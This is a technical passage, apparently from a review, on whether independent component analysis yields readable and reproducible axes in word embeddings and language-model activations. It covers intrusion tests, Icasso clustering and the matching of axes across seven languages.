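Musil and Mareček used human judges to test both directions of all 512 axes in their news vectors, with 1,024 questions in total. Each question showed the four most extreme words in one direction, plus an intruder from the top 10 per cent of another axis. Three people answered independently. Musil and Mareček then gave similar questions to the language model GPT-3.5 and, in a smaller trial, to GPT-4. The table shows the percentage of intruders that each found. Guessing would find 20 per cent.

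| judge | original word2vec axes | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| three people, average | 31 | not tested | 42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28 | 27 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | not tested | 51 |

All three people picked the correct intruder in 190 of the ICA questions, compared with 90 of the questions for the original axes. They all picked the same wrong word in 82 of the ICA questions and 120 of those for the original axes.

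A score of 42 per cent is better than it looks if most axes have a theme in only one direction, because about half the questions then have no good answer. If people always find the intruder when there is a theme and guess otherwise, this score implies that about 276 of the 1,024 directions have a theme. That is just over half of the axes, if no axis has more than one. The same calculation gives about 27 per cent of the original word2vec axes. By this estimate, ICA doubles the number of readable axes, but nearly half still cannot be read from their top four words.

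In the automated test, GPT-3.5 tended to choose words in certain positions, so Musil and Mareček asked each question five times, with the intruder in a different place each time, and required at least three correct answers. They also drew the four theme words at random from the top 20, which tests a little more of the axis than the human version did. Because the questions differed, the model's results can be compared with people's only in total, not question by question. ICA did clearly better than the original axes in both versions. That is enough to rank methods, but it doesn't show that the model and a person would judge a particular axis alike.

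Some axes are coherent but have odd meanings. One of the news axes has *Copperfield*, *Beckham*, *Letterman* and *Goliath* near the top because they all follow *David*. Another groups abbreviations for members of the US Congress, such as *R-Mich* and *D-Ohio*. The components show how words are organised in a particular corpus, and Musil and Mareček conclude that the components do not look like the basic units of meaning that some linguists have proposed.

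### How few scores a word needs

If axes correspond to themes, a handful of scores should be enough to describe most words. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this by keeping each word's k largest scores, regardless of sign, so the axes kept can differ between words. They set the other scores to zero and used the reduced vectors to solve analogies. To complete "*Paris* is to *France* as *Berlin* is to ___", they added the vectors for *France* and *Berlin* and subtracted the one for *Paris*. The answer counted as correct if *Germany* was among the ten nearest words. The table gives the average accuracy over 14 kinds of analogy.

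| scores kept | ICA | varimax | PCA | ZCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 300 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

With ten scores, ICA keeps about two thirds of the full accuracy and varimax keeps one third. ICA's advantage has almost disappeared at 100 scores, and at 300 all the methods are equally accurate because they differ only by a rotation. On vectors that keep their original variances, ICA's lead at ten scores is smaller, at 0.41 against 0.29 for the best method in the varimax family.

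The averages hide large differences between kinds of knowledge. Results with ten ICA scores are close to those with all 300 for the capitals of well-known countries (0.90 against 0.97) and nationality adjectives (0.90 against 0.99). They are much worse for turning adjectives into adverbs (0.02 against 0.13) and placing cities in American states (0.33 against 0.72). The correlation between the vectors' cosines and human ratings of word similarity shows a similar split. Reducing the vectors to ten scores lowers it from 0.71 to 0.66 on one general list of word pairs, but from 0.15 to 0.04 on a list of verb pairs. The few largest scores seem to capture a word's topic well, while much of its grammar and finer meaning lies in the many small ones.

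### Axes that remain related

In practice, the axes are uncorrelated but not fully independent, even though labels such as [dishes] and [beer] suggest separate ingredients of meaning. Oyama and colleagues measure the remaining dependence between two axes i and j by the average of s_i²s_j² over all words. If the axes are independent, this equals the average of s_i² times the average of s_j², which is 1. In the earlier example of 100 words, *galley* contributes 81 to the sum, the other 18 ship and food words contribute 1 each, and the remaining 81 words contribute 1 in total, so the average is 1. Uncorrelated axes can have a higher average because positive and negative products cancel in a correlation, but squared products cannot.

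In the text8 vectors, the value is 1.93 for [dishes] and [beer] but 0.99 for [dishes] and an axis headed by *statesman*. It reaches 2.32 for [dna] and [acid]. Many words have large scores on both of those axes, including *ribose* and *deoxyribose*. Words with large scores on both [greek] and [goddess] include *demeter* and *hephaestus*.

To test whether dependence reflects meaning more generally, Oyama and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o mini which of two other axes was closer in theme to each of the 100 most skewed axes, judging by the top five words of each. One was the axis most strongly dependent on the skewed axis, and they drew the other at random from the 30 per cent with the weakest dependence. The model chose the strongly dependent axis 69 per cent of the time and the weakly dependent one 27 per cent. When they used the fifth most dependent axis instead, the figures were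 56.5 and 40.5 per cent. Dependence therefore does reflect similarity of theme, but only loosely.

The dependence between axes is also useful. Oyama and colleagues reduced the 300 axes to ten by averaging them in groups. Grouping dependent axes together gave a correlation of 0.18 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.12 for random groups.

For these reasons, it is safer to read an axis as a region of related vocabulary than as a self-contained unit of meaning. The axes [dna] and [acid], for example, both cover parts of biochemistry, and a word's score on one gives some information about the size of its score on the other. A different rotation is unlikely to remove this dependence, because ICA has already searched for the rotation that minimizes it.

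### Readable in one run

Nearly all of these tests examine the axes from a single run of ICA. For example, the ten repetitions used to compute each DistRatio in the main comparison changed the intruders but not the axes. Musil and Mareček did compare two runs on the same vectors, and report that a large proportion of the components in one run had exactly one close counterpart in the other, but they don't state the proportion.

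Li and colleagues ran ICA ten times on each of three languages and grouped similar axes into 300 clusters per language. Only 118 clusters in English, 64 in Japanese and 104 in Chinese scored above 0.8 on a reproducibility index with a maximum of 1. An axis can therefore have a clear label and pass an intrusion test in one run but not appear in the next.

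## Repeating the analysis: which axes come back within one language

PCA returns the same axes every time it runs on the same matrix, whereas FastICA usually returns some axes that agree closely between runs and others that do not. A single run does not show which axes are reproducible, so researchers run the algorithm many times and compare the results. Li and colleagues did this with Icasso, a procedure that Himberg and Hyvärinen tried out on recordings of brain activity.

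### Why the runs differ

FastICA stops at a local optimum, a set of axes that is better than any similar set but not necessarily better than a very different one. Different starting points can lead to different optima, some much worse than the best. A more thorough search would solve this problem.

A better search does not help when the data do not fit the model X = AS, because several sets of axes can then be equally good. With overlapping themes such as [dna] and [acid], one optimum might give each theme its own axis, while another might use one axis for their shared vocabulary and a second for the contrast between them.

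The last cause is the limited number of words. A different set of 50,000 would give slightly different axes, and repeated runs on the same words cannot reveal this error because they all share it.

*Cross-ISI for Consistent Run Selection*, a UMBC laboratory's guide, points out that algorithms that return the same solution every time often return a poor one, and that more flexible algorithms tend to vary more, so perfect agreement between runs is not a goal in itself.

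### How Icasso works

Icasso has five steps.

1. Run FastICA M times, changing the random start, the sample of words or both. Li and colleagues used ten runs on 300-dimensional vectors, which gives 3,000 components.
2. Calculate the correlation between every two components and drop the sign, since the sign of an axis is arbitrary.
3. Treat each component as a cluster of one, then merge the two clusters whose members are most similar on average. Repeat until a chosen number of clusters remains. Going from 3,000 clusters to 300 takes 2,700 mergers.
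4. Give each cluster a quality index, which is high if its members resemble one another and do not resemble other components.
5. Represent each cluster by its central member, the component with the highest total similarity to the rest of the cluster.

If all the runs use the same whitened matrix Z, the correlations have a simple geometric meaning. Two axes w and v give the words the scores wᵀZ and vᵀZ, and the correlation between these scores is

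wᵀ(ZZᵀ/n)v = wᵀv,

which is the cosine of the angle between the axes. A correlation of 0.9 means that they are 26 degrees apart, and one of 0.3 means 73 degrees. Axes from the same run are perpendicular, so their correlation is 0. The squares of an axis's correlations with all 300 axes of another run add up to 1, and therefore at most one of those correlations can exceed 0.71. A perfectly reproducible axis would produce a cluster of ten, with one member from each run.

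Step 3 merges clusters by average linkage, but other rules are possible. Himberg and Hyvärinen rejected single linkage, which compares only the most similar pair of members, because it is more sensitive to noise. Complete linkage, which compares the least similar pair, merged clusters inconsistently in their trials when they asked for fewer clusters than the data had dimensions. Anglada-Girotto, Miravet-Verde and colleagues (*robustica*, 2022) compared six clustering algorithms for repeated ICA on biological data and preferred DBSCAN, which groups densely packed points and can leave stray points unclustered.

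The number of clusters is also a matter of judgement. Himberg and Hyvärinen suggest starting with the number of dimensions and examining the result. When they tried automatic criteria on one data set, one gave 9 clusters, another 12 and a third 21.

Himberg and Hyvärinen used a two-minute recording of magnetic signals from the brain, which they reduced from 122 channels to 20 dimensions. They ran FastICA 15 times and found 11 particularly tight clusters, six of which they traced to eye movements, the heart, biting and a digital watch. The fourth most reliable component had no known explanation but remained reliable in repeated experiments and under other settings, so an axis can be reproducible without having an obvious meaning. A real source can also be hard to reproduce, since the two components from biting became less reliable, especially when Himberg and Hyvärinen switched FastICA from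 kurtosis to tanh.

The central members used to represent clusters can come from different runs, so they are not exactly perpendicular to one another. UMBC adds that a single representative loses information when a cluster contains more than one kind of component. One alternative is to use the clusters to find the most typical run and keep all its axes. Hyvärinen tells users of ISCTEST, software for comparing components from separate data sets, to supply ordinary ICA results because ISCTEST is not compatible with the Icasso package.

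### What the quality index measures

For a cluster C, the quality index is

I_q(C) = (average similarity inside C) − (average similarity between members of C and all other components).

The inside average includes each component's similarity to itself, which is always 1. In a cluster of ten, 10 of the 100 terms are therefore 1 whatever the runs produced. If every two members correlate at 0.9, the inside average is

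(10 × 1 + 90 × 0.9)/100 = 0.91.

Now suppose that eight members correlate at 0.95 with one another and every other pair correlates at 0.3. The inside average falls to

(10 × 1 + 56 × 0.95 + 34 × 0.3)/100 = 0.73,

and the cluster fails a cut-off of 0.8, although eight of the ten runs found almost the same axis.

The outside average has little effect on the index in 300 dimensions. An axis's squared correlations with another run's axes add up to 1, so its average absolute correlation with them cannot exceed 1/√300, or about 0.058. The table gives the inside average for several clusters and the lowest index each could have, assuming ten runs of 300 axes and at most one axis from each run in a cluster.

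| cluster | inside average | lowest possible index |
|---|---|---|
| ten members, all pairs at 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| ten members, eight agreeing at 0.95, other pairs at 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| five members, all pairs at 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| two members, correlating at 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| one member | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The index measures how tight a cluster is, not how many runs contributed to it. An axis for ships that appeared in nearly the same form in five of ten runs could therefore score higher than an axis that appeared in all ten with correlations of 0.9. A component that appeared only once, and so was not reproducible at all, would score at least 0.95. Average linkage can easily leave such single-component clusters, because it merges the most similar components first and stops at the chosen number of clusters, so a component unlike any other may never be merged.

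Researchers in other fields often add a condition on cluster size. According to UMBC, Icasso users usually accept a cluster only if its index exceeds a threshold and its size lies within a set range. *Optimal dimensionality selection for independent component analysis of transcriptomic data*, a study of gene activity, ran FastICA 100 times and grouped the components using DBSCAN with a minimum group size of 50, counting two components as neighbours if their absolute correlation was at least 0.9. *Bacterial stress rewires diatom chronobiology and ecosystem function* describes a rule that accepts a cluster only if it includes components from a minimum fraction of all runs.

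*Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder* cites precedents in brain imaging for the cut-off of 0.8. To meet it, a full cluster of ten in 300 dimensions needs an average correlation of about 0.8 between different members, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 37 degrees. Two axes that far apart would usually share a theme, but their top three words could differ.

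### New starts and new samples of words

Himberg and Hyvärinen distinguish two kinds of reliability. An axis is algorithmically reliable if it reappears when the search starts from a different point, and statistically reliable if it reappears when the data change slightly, as they would in a different sample.

The bootstrap is the usual way to test statistical reliability. For each run, a program draws 50,000 words at random from the original 50,000, putting each word back after drawing it, so some words appear several times and about 37 per cent do not appear at all.

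Rerunning FastICA from a different starting point and rerunning it on bootstrap samples can give opposite results. Suppose an axis exists only because of one stray word with a score of 35. Changing the starting point leaves that word in the data, so FastICA can find the axis every time. A bootstrap sample omits the word about 37 per cent of the time, and the axis then has no support. An axis based on 1,400 words would keep about 885 of them in a typical bootstrap sample and hardly move.

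Random starts can also make noise look reproducible. If two sources are Gaussian, no direction in the plane they span is special. But in any finite set of words, chance makes one rotation look slightly less Gaussian than the others, and searches from many starting points can all converge on it. The two resulting clusters would have an index near 1. If each run used a fresh set of words, the best rotation would change from run to run.

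Even then, the two axes could pass the cut-off. If the rotations were spread evenly and the clustering divided the axes into two groups, each covering a quarter turn, the average correlation between different members of a group would be 8/π², or 0.81. With ten runs, the index would be about 0.83, even though only the plane would be reproducible and the individual axes in it would have no fixed direction.

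Li and colleagues used stabilized-ica, an implementation of Icasso written by Captier and colleagues. Its guide, *Icasso algorithm*, gives the same formula for the index and refers to a component's "associated cluster of n_runs components", which suggests that each run always contributes one member. None of the steps it describes enforces this, and it mentions no minimum cluster size. The technical reference, *sica.base.StabilizedICA*, lists the central members and their indexes among the results, but not the cluster sizes.

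By default, the software changes only the random start. The bootstrap is optional and, according to the reference, can require heavy computation because the program must whiten the data again for every run. Li and colleagues mention no resampling, so their results probably measure only algorithmic reliability.

### English, Japanese and Chinese

When Li and colleagues sorted each language's 300 clusters by quality index, the curve dropped clearly below 0.8, so they used that value as the cut-off. This kept 118 clusters in English (39 per cent), 64 in Japanese (21 per cent) and 104 in Chinese (35 per cent).

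These percentages only approximate the share of axes that recur. They could be too high, because small clusters score well and Li and colleagues do not report cluster sizes, or too low, because a cluster can fail even when eight runs agree closely. The labels do not show which axes recur, since a component that appears only once can still have a readable theme.

The choice of 300 components probably also affects the result. It matches the number of dimensions in the vectors, but there is no reason to expect exactly 300 themes. According to the stabilized-ica guide, extracting too few components can fuse separate sources, and extracting too many can split one source into noisy parts. The guide recommends comparing the indexes for several numbers of components and choosing a number that keeps most of the information without producing many unstable axes. A smaller number might give a higher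 proportion of reproducible axes in all three languages.

Li and colleagues find it unsurprising that English comes first, because it is the source language of the bilingual dictionaries they used to choose part of the vocabulary. They had expected Japanese and Chinese to be about equal. They suggest that Chinese has more stable clusters because each Chinese word corresponds to more English words, which would mean that each Chinese word carries more meanings and that the sample is larger.

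It is hard to see how being the source language of a dictionary would make FastICA return the same English axes more often, because ICA does not use translations. For every language it receives one vector for each of 50,000 words, so the sample is the same size even though the English-Chinese dictionary has 1.9 English words for each Chinese one (25,969 to 13,768) and the English-Japanese dictionary has 1.1 for each Japanese one (22,531 to 21,003). The dictionaries supplied only 6,903 of the 50,000 words, or 14 per cent, and the rest came from frequency lists.

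The strength of the non-Gaussian signal is a more natural explanation, because a stronger signal gives a sharper optimum, which should be easier to find again. This would fit the high English count but not the Chinese and Japanese counts, because Yamagiwa and colleagues found a lower median kurtosis for Chinese axes than for Japanese ones. However, a median does not describe the strongest third of the axes.

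The reason for the Japanese result is therefore still unknown. The Japanese vectors may have more optima of similar quality, or more of the runs may have stopped before converging. The dictionary explanation would be easy to test by repeating the analysis on the 50,000 most frequent words of each language, without any words chosen from a dictionary.

### When the search does not settle

A FastICA run has converged when another update hardly moves the axes. Those axes may still not be reproducible, because a run can converge on an optimum that no other run finds. Several runs can also approach the same optimum but stop at different distances from it, which lowers the quality index even though more updates would have brought them together. The default limit in stabilized-ica is 2,000 updates per run, whereas Yamagiwa and colleagues allowed 10,000.

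In Yamagiwa and colleagues' small English model, most of the rise in DistRatio between 100 and 10,000 updates came early, with the ratio reaching 1.47 after 200 updates and 1.52 after 1,000. These figures are less informative about individual axes, because an average over all 300 can stay almost the same while some axes are still changing direction.

Li and colleagues had a more serious problem with BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. To compare words in the same contexts, they needed sentences translated into all three languages, so they ran a preliminary trial on a collection of translated TED talks. ICA did not converge in this trial, which they attributed mainly to the small amount of data, and they left out the results.

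Liu and Han had the same difficulty with the internal activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers, even with a million activations per layer. They identified two causes. Some activation vectors are much longer than others, which destabilises the search. A few components also settle slowly or oscillate, and the standard rule is to reject the whole run unless every component has settled.

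To address the first problem, they used row normalisation, which divides each activation by its length before centring and whitening. (They write activations as rows, whereas words are columns here.) For the second, they added a fallback rule that accepts a layer if the 95th percentile of the components' latest changes is below the threshold. The table shows how many of the 12 layers passed with a million activations each.

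| rule | original activations | normalised activations |
|---|---|---|
| every component must settle | 2 | 8 |
| fallback to the 95th percentile | 6 | 10 |

Together the two changes raised the number from 2 to 10 and reduced total updates from 3,492 to 2,741. The fallback makes the test easier to pass but does not make the remaining components settle. With 768 components, about 38 can still be moving when the program accepts the layer. Liu and Han keep these components but mark them as unstable. If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again.

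Their results also cast some doubt on Li and colleagues' diagnosis. With normalised activations and the strict rule, 9 layers converged with 1,000 activations, 5 with 3,000, 6 with 10,000, 7 with 100,000 and 8 with a million. More data did not always help, and uneven vector lengths may have contributed to the failure with BERT. Convergence with 1,000 activations does not show that the axes are meaningful, though. With that many activations in 768 dimensions, an axis pointing at a single activation would have a kurtosis of nearly 600, so a search can settle quickly on directions that have no wider meaning.

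Normalisation can also change the axes that ICA returns, because dividing each vector by its own length is not a linear transformation. The labelling test showed that most of Liu and Han's new axes were still readable, at least among the components that had converged.

Liu and Han call a component stable when it has stopped changing within one fit. Their convergence tests compare layers, amounts of data and stopping rules, but not the axes found from different random starts. The improvement from 2 layers to 10 therefore does not show how many of the components would reappear in another run.

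### Retrained vectors, other texts and other vocabularies

Icasso repeats ICA on the same vectors, so a theme that appears in all ten runs could still depend on that particular fastText training run, its training text or the words the researchers selected.

Retraining would not change the ICA axes if it only rotated or stretched the embedding, because ICA removes both effects. Rettenmeier's repeated word2vec runs suggest that much of the change is of this kind, since the cosine between *cat* and *dog* barely changed. But one stable cosine does not guarantee stable axes, because ICA depends on the long tails of the distributions, where changes to a few words can have a large effect. Zobnin's comparison of two fastText models showed that leading axes can remain stable after retraining while later ones change, although those axes were principal components.

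Icasso could directly test whether the same axes return when the embeddings are retrained. A researcher could train ten sets of vectors on the same text, run ICA on each, and cluster the 3,000 components by their scores for the same 50,000 words. This requires no translation or alignment of the coordinates. Repeating the procedure with different texts would show which axes are specific to one corpus. In both cases, the number of separate training runs represented in each cluster would be as important as the cluster's quality index.

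Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA to two sets of English embeddings, fastText vectors and 100,000 BERT vectors for words in context, then paired the axes that correlated most strongly. The best matches included axes for first names, numbers, and ships and the sea, so some themes can survive a change of both model and training text. On the BERT axis for ships and the sea, *shore* scored high where it meant the land beside the sea and almost zero in the phrase *shore up*. The evidence is partial because the comparison used only one ICA solution for each model, and selecting the highest correlations makes the agreement look better than it would for axes paired in advance.

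Liu and Han found similar results with static token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a language model assigns to words and parts of words before it takes context into account. These are closer to fastText vectors than the activations are. Liu and Han ran ICA on about 50,000 of them from GPT-2, 256,000 from Gemma 2 2B and 248,000 from Qwen 3.5 2B. In all three models, the five strongest components for the word *bank* included one about banks. They also included one about money in Gemma and Qwen, and one for the letter B in GPT-2 and Qwen.

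The embeddings also have axes for features other than topics, such as letters. In Qwen, *king* and *queen* share a component labelled "Royal", but *queen* also scores high on components for women and the letter Q, and *king* on one for the letter K. Liu and Han did not correlate the scores of all shared words across the models, so similar labels in separate models do not prove that the axes match.

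The choice and weighting of words affect the axes even when the vectors stay the same. Yamagiwa and colleagues weighted words in proportion to their frequency in their small English model, after comparing equal weights with weights proportional to p^α, where p is a word's frequency and α is 1/2, 3/4 or 1. In tests on analogies and word similarity that used only a few scores per word, an α of either 3/4 or 1 worked best. Li and colleagues gave every word equal weight, so rare words influenced their axes as much as common ones. Their counts of reproducible clusters apply to one list of 50,000 words, and a list with fewer rare words could give different counts.

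## Matching axes across seven languages

A theme that depends on one corpus or word list is unlikely to appear in another language, so comparing languages is a stricter test of an axis than repeating ICA on the same vectors. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, matching the axes of the other six languages to the English axes.

### From separate analyses to a table of correlations

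Grave and colleagues' fastText model for each language has a vocabulary of two million words. Yamagiwa and colleagues selected 50,000 words from each vocabulary. They first took the words that appear in the MUSE dictionaries, which Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) released with *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, and then added the most frequent remaining words.

PCA and FastICA were run once on each language, and the sign of any axis with negative skewness was flipped. FastICA received no translations, so the English axes had no influence on the Spanish ones. The dictionaries partly influenced which words it analysed, since 10,154 Spanish words, a fifth of the vocabulary, appear in the pairs used for matching.

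The translations themselves came in only after ICA had finished. The table shows how many dictionary pairs had both words in the chosen vocabularies.

| language | pairs | different English words | different foreign words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 11,965 | 4,991 | 10,154 |
| Russian | 10,883 | 4,996 | 9,512 |
| Arabic | 11,559 | 4,988 | 9,650 |
| Hindi | 8,689 | 4,983 | 7,149 |
| Chinese | 8,645 | 4,965 | 6,521 |
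| Japanese | 6,992 | 4,821 | 5,715 |

The correlation between an English axis i and a Spanish axis j is the correlation coefficient between the English words' scores on i and the Spanish words' scores on j over all 11,965 word pairs. With 300 axes in each language, there are 90,000 correlations.

An English word with several translations counts several times, on average 2.4 times for Spanish and 1.5 times for Japanese. Yamagiwa and colleagues gave repeated words less weight when they compared fastText with BERT, but they do not mention doing so when comparing languages.

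### Greedy pairing

Yamagiwa and colleagues paired the axes greedily. They matched the two axes with the highest correlation in the table of correlations, deleted their row and column, and repeated this until every axis had a partner. Here is an invented example with three axes in each language.

| | Spanish A (the sea) | Spanish B (fruit and vegetables) | Spanish C (cooking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English ships | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
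| English food | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| English plants | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The greedy procedure first pairs ships with A (0.70), then food with B (0.60). This leaves plants with C (0.10), and the three correlations total 1.40. Pairing food with C (0.55) and plants with B (0.50) instead would raise the total to 1.75. The greedy procedure gains 0.05 on the food axis but loses 0.40 on the plant axis, which then appears to have no Spanish counterpart. If food and C correlated at only 0.15, the greedy pairing would be the best, with a total of 1.40 against 1.35.

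The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, always finds the pairing with the highest total correlation and would be fast enough for 300 axes. Using the greedy procedure instead probably makes little difference to the strongest matches. Because the axes within a language are uncorrelated, the squared correlations between one axis and all the axes of another language add up to roughly 1 at most, so an axis that correlates at 0.8 with one partner can't exceed about 0.6 with another. Mistakes are more likely among moderate correlations, where one theme in English overlaps with two in Spanish.

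Either method gives every axis a partner, however poor the match. Matching each language only to English also leaves the other language pairs unchecked. If a Spanish axis and a Japanese axis both correlate at 0.7 with the same English axis, their correlation with each other could be as low as −0.02, because each could share a different part of the English theme.

### How strong the matches are

Yamagiwa and colleagues sorted the English axes by their average correlation with the matched axes in the six other languages. The first five concern first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals. For each of the first 100 axes, they took the five highest-scoring English words that had translations in all the other languages. These words and their translations score high on the matched axes in all seven languages, but these 100 axes are only the best-matched third of the total.

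Yamagiwa and colleagues plot the correlations for all 300 axes as one curve per language, on a scale from 0 to 0.8. They don't publish the numerical values, so readers can't count how many axes exceed 0.5 in Spanish or Japanese. They sorted the axes by average correlation, so the average has to fall from the first axis to the last.

They also show the correlations between all pairs of the first 100 English axes and the first 100 Spanish ones. With ICA, the matched axes have clearly positive correlations and most other pairs are close to zero. With PCA, the matched correlations are lower and many of the others are well away from zero.

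This contrast does not mean that the languages have more in common after ICA. Both methods rotate the same whitened vectors, and rotating either language leaves the sum of the squared correlations in the table unchanged, apart from small differences that arise because the dictionary covers only part of the vocabulary. In two dimensions, for instance, two languages that agree perfectly could give either of these tables:

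| | Spanish axis 1 | Spanish axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English axis 1, corresponding axes | 1 | 0 |
| English axis 2, corresponding axes | 0 | 1 |
| English axis 1, Spanish axes turned by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| English axis 2, Spanish axes turned by 45 degrees | −0.71 | 0.71 |

The squares add up to 2 in both cases. ICA, run separately in each language, finds axes that concentrate the agreement in single pairs, whereas PCA spreads it over many. One reason is that principal components with similar variances mix easily, as Zobnin found. Another may be the rule for signs, because principal components have much less skewness than ICA axes, so two corresponding components can easily point in opposite directions. Their correlation would then be strongly negative, and a matching procedure that starts from the highest values would miss it.

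Some of the weak ICA matches may be due to variation between ICA runs rather than differences between languages. Li and colleagues found that well under half of the clusters from repeated runs on one language were reproducible by their criterion, and an axis that doesn't reappear in a second English run is unlikely to appear in a Spanish one. Matching two English runs by the same greedy procedure would show how high the curve could be if the languages agreed perfectly.

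### What chance would produce

Some unrelated axes correlate by chance, and greedy pairing selects the highest correlations. If we treat the roughly 5,000 different English words in the dictionary pairs as independent observations, a chance correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√5,000, or 0.014. The largest of 90,000 such correlations would be about 4.4 standard deviations above zero, or 0.06.

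Chance would also produce a falling curve. By a similar calculation, greedy pairing in a table of noise would give a correlation of about 0.06 for the first pair, 0.04 for the 150th and roughly zero for the last. A match at 0.5 is far above this range, but one at 0.08 is not clearly above it.

Large chance correlations are more likely than this calculation suggests because ICA axes have long tails. A single dictionary pair that scores 15 on an English axis and 20 on an unrelated Spanish axis adds 15 × 20/5,000 = 0.06 to their correlation. The effect is larger if the English word has three translations with similar scores. Yamagiwa and colleagues give no significance test, so their study has no cut-off between axes that two languages share and axes that were paired only because they were left over at the end.

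### Translating words with the matched axes

The correlations were calculated from the same word pairs used to match the axes. A translation test gives more independent evidence, because Yamagiwa and colleagues matched the axes using one set of English words and translated 1,500 others. They translated these into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian, so the test leaves out four of the six languages in the main comparison.

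For ICA, the researchers scaled each word's scores to unit length, put the axes in matching order and found the nearest of 50,000 foreign words. That word counted as correct if it was a listed translation. The 1,500 words have 2,975 listed translations in Spanish, about two each, so a random guess would be right about once in 25,000 tries.

To find the nearest word, they used a measure from Conneau and colleagues called cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS). Some vectors, known as hubs, are close to a great many others and would appear as the translation of too many words. For an English vector x, already mapped into the foreign space, and a foreign vector y, the measure is

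CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y),

where r is a vector's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.60 with x and an r of 0.55, while another word has a cosine of 0.56 and an r of 0.40. Leaving out r(x), which is the same for both, the hub gets 0.65 and the other word gets 0.72 and wins.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared ICA with two supervised methods, which learn a map W from known translations. Let the columns of X now be the English vectors of the training pairs, and the same columns of Y the vectors of their translations. Least squares chooses the W that minimises

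‖WX − Y‖²,

the sum of all squared differences between the mapped English vectors and their translations. It can set all 90,000 entries of W freely, and the solution is W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

The Procrustes method minimises the same quantity but requires W to be orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect the English vectors but can't stretch them. Conneau and colleagues give the solution as W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ. The method relies on the assumption that the two spaces have approximately the same shape, which *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) examines. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applies the method to vectors from current language models.

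ICA and PCA allow far less adjustment at this stage, because the dictionary is used only to match English axes with foreign axes. Yamagiwa and colleagues call both transformations unsupervised but acknowledge that "the axis permutation is supervised".

They tested the vectors from Grave and colleagues and the MUSE library's vectors, which Conneau and colleagues had already aligned across languages. They repeated each test on randomly distorted vectors. The table gives the percentage of correct translations, averaged over the five languages.

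| method | Grave vectors | Grave vectors, distorted | MUSE vectors | MUSE vectors, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| least squares | 84.7 | 55.3 | 78.9 | 51.4 |
| Procrustes | 85.0 | 18.7 | 78.4 | 20.2 |
| ICA | 19.5 | 18.6 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| PCA | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

ICA's 19.5 per cent is thousands of times better than guessing, and it was measured on words that weren't used to match the axes, so it is good evidence that many of the axes correspond. Conneau and colleagues' attempt to align two languages using only the means and covariances of the word vectors failed in a similar way to PCA.

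### Whether ICA is comparable to the supervised methods

On the undistorted Grave vectors, ICA is about 65 percentage points behind both supervised baselines, Procrustes and least squares. It equals Procrustes only after the distortion, and even then is almost 37 points behind least squares. Yamagiwa and colleagues describe ICA's performance as comparable to that of the baselines, but their more modest statement that reordering the axes can "somewhat align" translations fits the results better.

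Even ICA's tie with Procrustes depends on how Yamagiwa and colleagues prepared the vectors. They whitened the vectors for ICA, which removed the stretching, but only centred them and scaled them to unit length for the supervised methods. If they had whitened the vectors for Procrustes too, it could have undone the distortion completely. It would also have fitted the training pairs at least as well as ICA, because reordering the axes is an orthogonal map and Procrustes finds the best orthogonal map.

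Least squares can absorb the distortion in principle. If the English vectors X become CX and the Spanish vectors Y become DY, the best map changes from W to DWC⁻¹, which sends each English word to D(Wx), the distorted version of the position W gave it. But D also changes the angles the program uses to choose the nearest word, and scaling the vectors to unit length before fitting adds a nonlinear change. The random matrices distorted the vectors enough for this to matter. Each was a product of two matrices of random normal numbers with a diagonal matrix of random stretching factors between them, and such a product almost flattens some directions.

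In theory the distortion should not affect ICA, but its accuracy fell from 27.2 to 22.7 per cent for Spanish and rose from 18.9 to 19.9 per cent for German, most likely because FastICA's search reached different optima. ICA's accuracy on the original vectors was lowest for Russian, at 11.3 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent for Procrustes on the same language.

A space with many shared axes can still translate badly, because the search gives all 300 axes equal weight, including those that greedy pairing matched last. On whitened vectors, the average cosine between a word and its translation is roughly the average of the 300 matched correlations. If 100 axes correlate at 0.6 and the other 200 at zero, the average cosine is 0.2, while the best of 50,000 unrelated words would reach about 0.25 by chance. Using only the 100 shared axes would raise the average to 0.6 and the best chance value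 to only about 0.43. Real words vary widely around these averages. Repeating the test with only the strongest matches would show how much of the gap comes from the weakly matched axes.

Conneau and colleagues developed a method that translates words more accurately than ICA and needs no dictionary. They trained a map against a second program that learned to distinguish mapped English vectors from real foreign ones. They then took words that were each other's nearest neighbours as a provisional dictionary and refined the map with Procrustes. Choosing among 200,000 words, the method scored 81.7 per cent for Spanish, 82.3 for French, 74.0 for German and 44.0 for Russian. ICA scored 53.0, 54.3, 45.8 and 19.7 per cent for the same languages on the MUSE vectors, even though it chose among only 50,000 words and used a dictionary to match its axes.

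However, Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that even an unsupervised map of this kind is learned from both languages together, whereas ICA finds the axes of each language separately. The translation test is more informative about whether those axes correspond than about how best to translate.

### Why ICA does better on the MUSE vectors

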